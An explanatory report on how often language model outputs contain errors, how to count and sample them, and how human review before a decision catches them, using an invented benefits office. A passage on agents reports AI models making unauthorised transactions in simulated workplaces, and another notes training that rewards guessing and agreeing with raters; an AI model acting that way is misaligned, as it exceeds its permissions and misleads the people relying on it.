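# Error rates of language model outputs and how they shape human review before decisions

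## What counts as an error, and what review before a decision does

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Doctors use such models to write up consultations and get second opinions, lawyers to search case law, public offices to summarise files and draft letters, and programmers to write code. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) report in *First, do NOHARM* that 66% of American physicians use them. Some of the models' output is wrong, and developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it. Whether this review is worth doing depends on how often the model is wrong, how many of the errors the reviewer finds, and how much harm the missed errors cause.

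The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. After "You can appeal within 30", the token "days" might have a probability of 95% and "weeks" 1%. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks less likely tokens. At zero, it always picks the most likely one, which makes the output more consistent but not necessarily correct. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 at temperature zero to write notes of medical consultations, and doctors still found invented statements in the notes. The most likely continuation is often true. When it is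 false, for reasons that lie largely in the model's training, it reads as smoothly as a true one.

### Kinds of error

An error is a fault in an output that the person responsible for the decision would want corrected before relying on it, such as a missing allergy in a medical note. Clumsy phrasing in the same note usually does not count as an error.

Some errors are invented facts. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "Parisian Tiger", an animal that never existed, supposedly hunted to extinction in 1885. A question with a false premise can also lead a model to invent facts. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe a user who asks about Storyhouse, a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore, and a model that responds by describing its collection of novels.

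In much office work, the model has to keep to a source it is given, and the typical error is a statement the source does not support. The statement may contradict the source, as when an article reports that the American drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine and the summary says the regulator rejected it. It may also add something that is not in the source. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article about Paris whose summary mentions that the city is home to Europe's largest rainforest. A reviewer can confirm a contradiction by finding one passage, but has to check the whole source to be sure that an addition has no support. Even a true statement can be an error of this kind. Bang and colleagues describe a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and a model that answers "Paris" when the user asks where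 they took place according to the document.

The usual word for both faults is hallucination, which means stating something false or unsupported as if it were fact. Definitions vary, and Bang and colleagues reserve the word for output that is inconsistent with the training data or the input. By their definition, a model whose training data end in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games, although that answer is wrong by late 2024. The distinction is useful to developers because a model can avoid inventing a fact by declining to answer, but it needs newer information to correct an outdated one. A caseworker who relies on last year's benefit rate has the same problem whether or not the error counts as hallucination, so the broader definition is more useful for review.

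An omission leaves out something the reader needed. Every summary leaves things out, so the definition needs a standard for what should be included. For patients' discharge instructions, *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* defines an omission as clinically important information that is necessary for safe care and appears in a reference text but not in the model's version. Leaving a penicillin allergy that the patient mentioned out of a consultation note would be an omission. Omissions are easy to underestimate because the text that remains can look correct. When Wu and colleagues tested 20 general models and 4 specialised clinical tools on questions that doctors had sent to specialists, omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

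An error of reasoning or arithmetic can make a conclusion wrong even when all the facts are right. For example, a letter might list four payments of £85 and give the total as £360, or quote a two-year residence rule correctly but treat someone who arrived eighteen months ago as meeting it.

Errors also include wrong actions when a model works as an agent, meaning that it has access to tools, such as a search engine, a browser or a payment system, and operates them by issuing commands. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) records an agent that attached a person's name to a click command when a plain click was correct. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of legal agents, separates mistakes in calling a tool, such as passing the wrong article number to a statute database, from mistakes in reading what the tool returns, such as taking a case from 2018 to be from 2008. A reviewer can still open the correct record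 if the agent misread it, but that record may never have entered the file if the agent's query was wrong.

Some actions also take effect at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of the company's recent models, gives results from simulated workplaces built to provoke mistakes. The model's rate of unauthorised transactions was 6.8%, which fell to 4.3% under a policy that told it when to stop and ask the user for approval. The policy reduced the rate much more for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 38.0% to 7.4%.

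### What an error rate counts

Suppose a letter contains twenty factual claims, each a single statement that can be true or false on its own, and one is wrong. The error rate is 5% by claim but 100% by document, because the only document counted contains an error. If the letter belongs to a case file with three other documents, all free of errors, the rate is 25% by document and 100% by case. If the wrong claim is only a misspelt street name in a description of the claimant's old flat, the rate of serious errors is zero by any of these counts.

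Converting one of these rates into another requires knowing how the errors are distributed. Ten such letters with ten wrong claims among them have a claim-level error rate of 5%, but the number of faulty letters could be anywhere from one, if all the errors are in the same letter, to ten, if each letter has one. Real errors do cluster to some extent. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers with each error marked in place, 22.1% of the faulty answers contained more than one error.

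OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart comparing four models, shows error rates by claim and by response for the same answers. For the older GPT-4o, 12.9% of claims were incorrect, and 20.6% of responses had at least one major incorrect claim. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The average GPT-4o response also had 6.8 correct claims, which implies about one incorrect claim per response. Only about a fifth of responses had a major one, so either most of the incorrect claims were minor or several tended to occur in the same response.

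The threshold can also change between publications. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the response-level figure is the share of responses with at least one major factual error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) drops the word "major" and reports the share with at least one factual error. The later figures also come from prompts that OpenAI picked because models tend to fail on them, and the company warns that they are not everyday rates. The figures in the two publications therefore measure different quantities.

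Asgari and colleagues published raw counts that show how much an error rate depends on the unit counted. GPT-4 wrote 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations, under 18 experimental set-ups. Two doctors checked every sentence against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. A note had about 29 sentences on average, so there were 0.42 sentences with hallucinations per note, and as many as 42% of the notes may have contained at least one. The doctors called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. Major errors appeared in 84 of the 191 sentences, so at most 19% of the notes contained one.

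For omissions, they counted sentences of the transcript, and 1,712 of 49,590 (3.45%) were missing from the notes. The two percentages have different denominators, so they can't be meaningfully added, but the counts can be compared. Hallucinations were much more likely to be major than omissions were (44% against 16.7%), but omissions were far more common. There were 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations, so an office that tracked only hallucinations would have missed most of the major errors.

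Wu and colleagues counted errors by case and graded their severity on a scale based partly on the World Health Organization's definitions of harm. Errors with the potential for severe harm occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. For comparison, they scored a hypothetical doctor who did nothing, and found the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

Differences of this sort probably account for part of the spread in published figures. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, and the lowest matches the per-sentence rate in Asgari and colleagues' study. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that the share of correct claims falls gradually as responses get longer, so a rate measured on short answers will tend to understate the error rate of a model that writes long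 reports.

Counting errors by claim is the right way to find out where a model goes wrong. *DECK* (2026), which sorts hallucinations by how consistently and how confidently a model produces them, proposes splitting long answers into separate claims because one answer can contain errors that call for different detection methods. A biography, for example, may repeat a popular misconception and also make up obscure dates. Someone who has to approve or refuse an application instead needs to know the share of cases with at least one error serious enough to change the outcome.

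### Error rate, catch rate and escaped errors

The error rate, q, is the share of outputs in one defined use that contain at least one error of a stated severity. A use is defined by its instructions and workflow as well as its model. In Asgari and colleagues' experiments, the same model, GPT-4, produced 1 major hallucination across 25 notes with one prompt, and 25 across 25 notes when it had to extract a list of facts first and write from that list.

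The catch rate, s, is the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer finds and corrects. An error that passes review and reaches the decision is an escaped error. If a reviewer looks at every output, the rate of escaped errors is

q(1 − s)

Suppose that ten of 200 letters are faulty and the reviewer corrects eight of them. Then q is 0.05, s is 0.8, and the escaped-error rate is 0.05 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.01, so two of the 200 letters go out with errors.

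The formula holds only if q and s use the same unit and the same severity. A reviewer who corrects one serious error in a letter but misses another has not caught that letter, because it still goes out with a serious error. The catch rate for single errors will therefore be higher than the catch rate for whole letters, which is the one the formula uses.

Reviewers and automatic checks can also raise false alarms, marking a correct output, or a correct part of one, as wrong. If the reviewer in the example queries six of the 190 sound letters, those are six false alarms. They take up time, and reviewers sometimes introduce errors when they try to fix a sound letter. q(1 − s) doesn't include those errors.

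### Before the decision or after it

Review before a decision means that a person examines the model's output while it is still a draft and can change it. Appeals and audits come later. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, uses separate terms for the two stages in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). It uses "human involvement" for the part people play while the decision is being made and "human intervention" for a review that the affected person can request after a solely automated decision.

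Under the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a person is meaningfully involved in a decision if they can exercise real influence over it before it applies, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. If nobody can, British law treats the decision as solely automated, even if a member of staff clicked "approve".

An appeal corrects an error only if the affected person notices it and objects, which people seldom have reason to do when the error is in their favour. Appeals are also slow. Under the ICO's guidance, an organisation has up to a month to act on a request, or up to three months if the case is complex, and a wrong refusal may stand in the meantime. In an audit, staff examine a sample of past decisions whether or not anyone has complained. This shows how often the process goes wrong but doesn't correct errors outside the sample. The ICO does not accept spot checks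 as a substitute for human intervention because the affected person cannot trigger one.

### The benefits office

The calculations in later sections use an invented benefits office with invented figures. The office handles 1,000 claims a month, and each claim is one case. A language model reads the claimant's documents, finds the rule that applies, calculates the award and drafts the decision. It can misread a payslip, pick a rule that has since changed, get a sum wrong or leave a deduction out of the draft. A caseworker can review the draft before the office issues the decision.

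| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Benefit claims per month | 1,000 |
| Error rate, reading the documents | 2% |
| Error rate, finding the rule | 1% |
| Error rate, calculating the award | 1% |
| Error rate, drafting the decision | 1% |
| Time for a full review of one draft | 6 minutes |
| Share of faulty drafts that a full review catches | 70% |
| Time to repair a faulty draft | 10 minutes |
| Time to undo a wrong decision that escaped | 300 minutes |

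Each of the four error rates is the share of cases in which a step goes wrong despite correct inputs. An error counts if it would make the decision wrong. All times are staff time, so the 300 minutes exclude the mistake's effect on the claimant, who may have gone without the money for weeks.

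## Why language models keep producing errors

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In post-training, developers adjust the resulting base model to answer questions, follow instructions and make fewer false statements.

False text in the training data is one source of errors. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that pretraining would tend to produce a model that makes errors even if the training data contained no false statements.

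### From judging text to writing it

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" links writing to a simpler task called Is-It-Valid, which is to decide whether a plausible text is valid or an error. Half of the test items are valid texts, sampled according to how often they occur in the training data, and half are errors, picked at random from all the plausible ones.

A base model can do this task without further training because it assigns a probability to every text. Let |E| be the number of plausible errors. If the model gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, the text counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". This turns the generator into a classifier, and the following inequality connects the two:

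err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, and err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the classifier gets wrong. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more erroneous texts than valid ones. For a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones, the ratio is 1/364. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the threshold and their share of the training distribution. If err_iiv is 10%, |V|/|E| is 1/364 and δ is 2%, at least 17.7% of the model's outputs are wrong.

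*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, proves the bound by treating the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. When the classifier accepts an error, that error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as often. When the classifier rejects valid texts, their share of the training distribution is twice their share of the test, because only half of the test is valid. The model gives the texts with a probability of 1/|E| or less the same total probability as the training distribution does, to within δ. The valid texts among them can make up at most |V|/|E| of that total, and the rest goes to errors.

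Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if δ were large, training could improve the model's predictions by multiplying the probabilities of all the texts above the threshold by a common factor. When a good predictor lacks the information to determine a date, it spreads its probability over many plausible dates. That is sensible for prediction, but the program then draws one date and prints it.

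### Facts that appear only once

The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. Spelling has rules that a model can learn, so err_iiv is close to zero and the bound implies almost nothing, but a stranger's birthday can't be worked out from other people's birthdays. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already estimated how often a model faces such facts without having seen them. They used an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing, which takes the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample as the approximate chance that the next observation will be new.

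Suppose a training set contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. The singleton rate is then 20%. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further statements from the same sources would be about people whose birthdays aren't in the training set. A calibrated model assigns about that much probability to statements about these people, and nearly all the dates it produces for them are wrong. The number of singletons only indicates how many other facts are missing, and the model may still get the singletons right.

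The 2025 paper extends this result to prompts and to "I don't know" answers. With N training examples, its theorem gives, with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

for birthdays. In the example, the two middle terms subtract 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, which leaves a floor of about 18% minus δ. With only 10,000 statements, the sampling term alone would be 90 percentage points and the theorem would guarantee nothing. The original result has a weak point of its own. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, it needs an assumption about how evenly probability is spread over the unseen facts. Without that assumption, its error term grows with the training set until the bound is empty.

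*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship on simple models trained on 10,000 film records. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is why a hallucination rate below the share of one-off facts doesn't contradict the theorem. Repeating some training examples, as few as 5%, made the models less calibrated and cut hallucination by up to 40%.

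This floor does not apply to facts that recur in the training data, such as the capitals of countries. It should not apply to most book and article titles either, since they appear in catalogues, CVs and reference lists. Models have nonetheless invented many references, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that other causes, such as limited model capacity, may be responsible.

The theorem therefore explains only some of the errors in a benefits office. A model may invent the terms of an obscure local concession because its training data mentioned them once or never. When it misreads a payslip, however, the right figure is in its input. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a source it has been given, since checking its output against the source could filter out such errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier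 studies that a model can have the knowledge and still fail to retrieve, compare or apply it.

The way a model represents text can also cause errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes counting letters difficult. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

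### Why later training may reward guessing

Post-training removes many errors, and developers can also use it to teach a model to abstain, or say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, discourage abstaining. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under this scoring, a model does better on average by guessing than by abstaining, however small its chance of being right. With a 30% chance, for example, it averages 0.3 points if it guesses and 0 if it abstains.

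Now suppose a wrong answer loses L points. A guess that is right with probability p scores p − L(1 − p) on average, while abstaining still scores 0. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining only if p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Guessing pays above | Average score of a guess, 30% chance of being right | Average score of a guess, 80% chance of being right |
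|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Their 2026 paper shows how this scoring can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each wrong answer lost one point, GPT-5-mini would rank higher, with an average score of −0.05 against −0.56 for o4-mini.

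This shows that accuracy scores favour guessing. It is weaker evidence that the scores cause models to guess, because developers choose training methods for many reasons, and OpenAI evidently trained GPT-5-mini to abstain while most benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining. Human feedback may also contribute to errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites research in which raters preferred answers that agreed with them, and training on such ratings can reward agreement over accuracy.

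Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers. They concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, and stating one may not be enough. In February 2026 they tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with stated penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question. An office that adds "answer only if you are 90% sure" to its instructions should not assume that nine out of ten answers will be right.

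### Whether errors are inevitable

The bound applies to models that reproduce the distribution of their training text, which a useful system doesn't have to do. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Its δ is large, so the inequality permits an error rate of zero. A language model can get closer to this by looking facts up, running code for arithmetic and abstaining when neither gives an answer. But when a search finds nothing conclusive, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess, and a model that finds the correct benefit rate can still apply it incorrectly.

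OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that a model could find. It also says that a model can still avoid hallucinating by declining to answer those questions.

Others have argued that errors are unavoidable. The *System Hallucination Scale* paper describes a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input. The proof is compatible with the database example, since the database system avoids false statements by declining almost every input.

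In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) dispute the explanation that incentives cause these errors. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has to continue the text it receives. They argue that it has no internal way to detect that it lacks grounds for a claim, so "I don't know" is just another learned phrase. In their view, better scoring can change the style of the answers without removing the cause of the errors. In their experiments, false answers disappeared only when a separate program checked each claim against a structured store of facts and blocked those that failed.

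The SimpleQA results count against the strong form of this objection. GPT-5-mini got 43% of its answers right when it was free to abstain, but only 22% when told to answer every question. It therefore abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong, which is useful whatever mechanism produces the abstentions. They are far from reliable, though, since more than half of the remaining answers were still wrong. An external check can do better where a complete store of facts exists, as it does for a benefits office's payment rates but not for the meaning of a claimant's letter.

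None of these arguments gives the error rate of a particular product. The bound applies to base models under idealised conditions, while the systems that offices buy have been post-trained and often include search and other tools.

### Random and systematic errors

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. This is a random error, which changes between runs because the model samples different tokens. The model also got a letter-counting question wrong in all ten trials, a systematic error that recurs on the same kind of input.

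Random and systematic errors can occur at the same rate but have very different effects. In the benefits office, the model finds the wrong rule in 1% of cases, or ten claims a month. These could be ten unrelated mistakes, or they could be the only ten claims that month from self-employed parents, all decided under an outdated rule. In the second case, all the errors affect one group, and running the model again repeats them.

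In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common such repetition is. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, asked the model each one 15 more times with some randomness, and called the error self-consistent if every answer had the same meaning. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so the trend may not extend to today's leading models.

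Checks that look for disagreement between runs often miss self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer. One such check measures how much the meaning of answers varies across samples. When a small Llama model answered science questions, the check ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a correct one 88% of the time for inconsistent errors, but only 46% of the time for self-consistent ones, slightly worse than chance. Repeating a run at temperature zero is even less informative, since the answers will rarely differ.

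The 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues suggests that the problem persists in newer models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, but only from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. About a third to two thirds of the errors therefore remained, depending on the model. The check also removed some correct answers, which fell from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro.

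Running a model several times and taking the majority answer removes most random errors but leaves systematic ones. Suppose that a model gets 30 of 1,000 cases wrong on every run and has a 2% chance of error per run on each of the other 970. A single run produces about 49 errors. Taking the majority answer of three runs cuts the random errors from about 19 to about 1, but the 30 systematic errors would remain even after a hundred runs.

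### When different models make the same mistake

A second model can catch systematic errors if its own errors fall on different cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is

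p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

A weaker model might accept 10% of false claims and a stronger one 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept the same 0.5% of false claims, and disagreement between them exposes 90% of the stronger model's errors. If the weaker model shares all of the stronger one's errors, both accept the same 5% and disagreement exposes none. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between the text answers of the models they tested. With that correlation, the two models in this example would both accept the same 2.1% of false claims, more than four times the independent rate, and disagreement would expose only 57% of the stronger model's errors.

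Other studies find that models tend to make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while chance would produce 33%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

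A majority vote among models can repeat errors that the models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not reveal which model was right.

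Language models can all get the same question wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. No method that picks one of the models' answers can get those problems right. An estimate based on correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%, so pairwise figures can understate how often a whole group fails. The 5.2% rate is uncertain because it is based on only 17 problems, and any mistakes in the answer key would inflate it.

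Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This result seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' because the two studies counted different cases. Kim and colleagues looked only at cases in which both models were wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues started from one model's errors and included the many cases that a larger model may get right. Tan and colleagues' figure is closer to what an office needs to know about a second check, although it comes from a single pair of models and short factual questions.

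The second model's accuracy may matter more than its origin. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but barely changed how often both accepted a false claim. With one method of reading the models' internal states, that rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and with another it was 8.4% and 8.9%. Variety did help in Chen's tests when the models were of similar quality. A check that draws on different evidence avoids more of the shared errors. Two models trained before a benefit rate changed may both accept the old figure, but a comparison with the current rate table will expose it.

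## Measuring the error rate in a particular use

Published error rates help an organisation choose between models, but they may not match the error rate in its own drafts because they come from other tasks and often count errors differently.

### Why published rates do not transfer

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. As of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest scores, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the net score as

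100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Partial answers and abstentions count as zero, so the model answered about 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions incorrectly. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions. For Claude Fable 5.2, that is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. The published scores are rounded, so the exact value could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

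The 12% is the share of all questions that got a wrong answer. The 57% is the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. A model can have a low hallucination rate and still give unreliable answers. If it got 5 questions in 100 right, got 5 wrong and declined the other 90, its hallucination rate would be about 5%, although half of its answers would be wrong.

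Neither figure measures a model's error rate in a benefits office. The test gives models no documents or tools, and its questions are meant to be answerable only by experts. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. Most models scored lower on it than on the first version, although the models had not changed. Jackson and colleagues also warn that their grouping of models by reliability may not hold for easier or harder question sets.

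A benefits office gives its model the claimant's documents, so a test of faithfulness to supplied documents is closer to its work. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* has 120 tasks in which models read the documents of a legal matter and write memos, summaries and similar texts. A checking model looks for material hallucinations, meaning statements that contradict the documents or have no basis in them, and that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Three other language models grade each text against a list of criteria written for the task.

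| Model, at its highest setting | Material hallucinations per task | Criteria met | Tasks with all criteria met and no material hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.06 | 93.8% | 15.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1.68 | 96.0% | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.75 | 91.0% | 7.2% |

Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on the closed-book test, produced about twelve times as many material hallucinations per task as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Part of this gap may come from the checker, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, because related models can share errors. Artificial Analysis chose GPT-6 Sol after comparing several checkers.

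These figures are counts per task, so they don't give the share of faulty texts. The check also doesn't cover citations of statutes and case law, so a benefits decision that cited a repealed rule could pass it.

Refusals can change a published figure too. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives two results for the earlier Claude Fable 5 on the same set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93% when the testing company, Vals AI, passed refused questions to a second model, and 56% when it counted refusals as failures. An office that buys Fable 5 without the second model can expect a score closer to 56% on similar questions.

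### Drawing the sample

To measure the error rate in its own use, the benefits office first writes down what counts as an error. It might separate errors that change whether someone qualifies from those that change only the amount, and include a few borderline cases in the definition with the right verdict for each. It should write the definition before anyone looks at the sample, because people who have already seen the drafts may adjust it to fit them.

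The office then lists every draft the model produced in a given period and uses a random number generator to pick from the list. Easier methods give a biased sample. Complaints over-represent wrong refusals, and caseworkers tend to remember the strange drafts. If the model declined a case or stopped halfway, that case should stay on the list in its own category. Otherwise the error rate could fall just because the model declined more of the difficult cases.

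The sample has to contain the drafts as the model wrote them. If a caseworker has already corrected some of them, the result is the rate of escaped errors, not q. The office therefore needs to keep the original drafts. It also needs to keep the documents and rules the model had at the time, because a payslip that arrived a week later can make a sound draft look wrong.

### Checking the drafts

Two people check each draft against the documents and the current rules, and a third settles their disagreements, much as the doctors and the senior clinician did in Asgari and colleagues' study of medical notes. The checkers should work blind, without seeing each other's verdicts or the caseworker's corrections. A checker who knows that a colleague found nothing may read less carefully, and the second check would then add little.

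Suppose that the office samples 200 drafts. Both checkers mark the same 4 as faulty, each marks 3 more that the other passed, and the third person confirms all 10. The checkers agree on 194 of the 200 drafts, or 97%, which sounds excellent. But most drafts are sound, so two people who each marked 7 drafts at random would already agree on about 93%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

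κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The checkers' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.970 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932), or about 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The raw counts may be more informative. Both checkers marked only 4 of the 10 drafts that at least one of them marked.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many faulty drafts both checkers missed. The first checker found 4 of the second's 7, so the first probably finds about 57% of faulty drafts. If the first checker's 7 finds are 57% of the total, the sample contains about 12 faulty drafts, including about 2 that neither checker found. This calculation, which ecologists also use to estimate animal populations from repeated trapping, assumes that the two checkers miss errors independently. When some errors are hard for everyone to see, the true number is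 higher.

Low agreement between checkers can have two causes, which call for different remedies. If one checker overlooked a figure on a payslip, they will usually accept the correction at once, and the office needs more careful checking. If the two read the same rule differently, more care won't help, and the office has to clarify its definition or get a ruling on what the rule means. Some cases may remain disputed even then. With 10 clear errors and 4 disputed ones, the office could report 5% counting only the clear errors and 7% counting both, which is more honest than letting the third person's opinion decide the figure.

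Omissions need a separate procedure, because if the draft never mentions a deduction, the checker has nothing to look up. The checker should first read the claimant's documents and list what a correct decision would have to take into account, and only then open the draft.

The criteria in Harvey LAB-AA work in this way, and they give very different results from the search for hallucinations. Tasks have 44 to 90 criteria, with a median of 55. GPT-6.2 Astra had almost no material hallucinations but failed 6.2% of the criteria, or about three in a typical task. Some of these failures will be mistakes in what the model wrote and others will be omissions. Among the 15 leading entries, Muse Spark 1.3 met the largest share of criteria but also had the most material hallucinations, so its rank depends on which check an office uses.

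### From a sample to an interval

Ten faulty drafts in 200 is a rate of 5%, but another random sample might have contained 6 or 15. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate, in this case about 2.4% to 9%. The lower limit is the rate at which only 2.5% of such samples would contain 10 or more faulty drafts, and the upper limit is the rate at which only 2.5% would contain 10 or fewer. With 1,000 claims a month, the model could be producing anywhere from about 24 to 90 faulty drafts.

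Larger samples narrow the interval slowly. Checking four times as many drafts roughly halves its width, and 40 faulty drafts in 800 would give an interval of about 3.6% to 6.7%. Small samples can leave the error rate very uncertain. One prompt in Asgari and colleagues' experiments produced one major hallucination in 25 notes, which gives an interval of 0.1% to 20%.

The interval accounts only for chance in which drafts were sampled. It leaves out errors that both checkers missed, so if the overlap in their findings suggests 12 faulty drafts rather than 10, the whole range should move up. It also assumes that the office picked each draft separately. If the office had taken every draft from a few chosen days, an out-of-date rule on one of those days could have caused errors throughout that day's batch, and the 200 drafts would give a less precise estimate than the formula implies. The same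 problem arises when someone samples 20 letters and treats their 400 sentences as 400 separate observations.

A sample with no errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate is q, the chance of finding no faulty drafts among n is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives an upper limit of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 200 drafts without a fault, the office can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1.5%, but there could still be almost 15 faulty drafts a month. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the office would need 3,000 drafts without a fault, which is three months of claims.

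The rule is less accurate for very small samples, but the exact formula is easy to use for those. For example, Harvey LAB-AA has five tasks in each area of legal practice, so a model with no material hallucinations in any of the five could still produce them in up to 45% of tasks in that area.

### Rare and severe errors

The errors that matter most are often too rare to measure well with an ordinary sample. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 claims in a quarter come from self-employed people, whose income is harder to work out, and the office expects most of its severe errors in those claims. A simple random sample of 200 drafts would include only about 20 of them.

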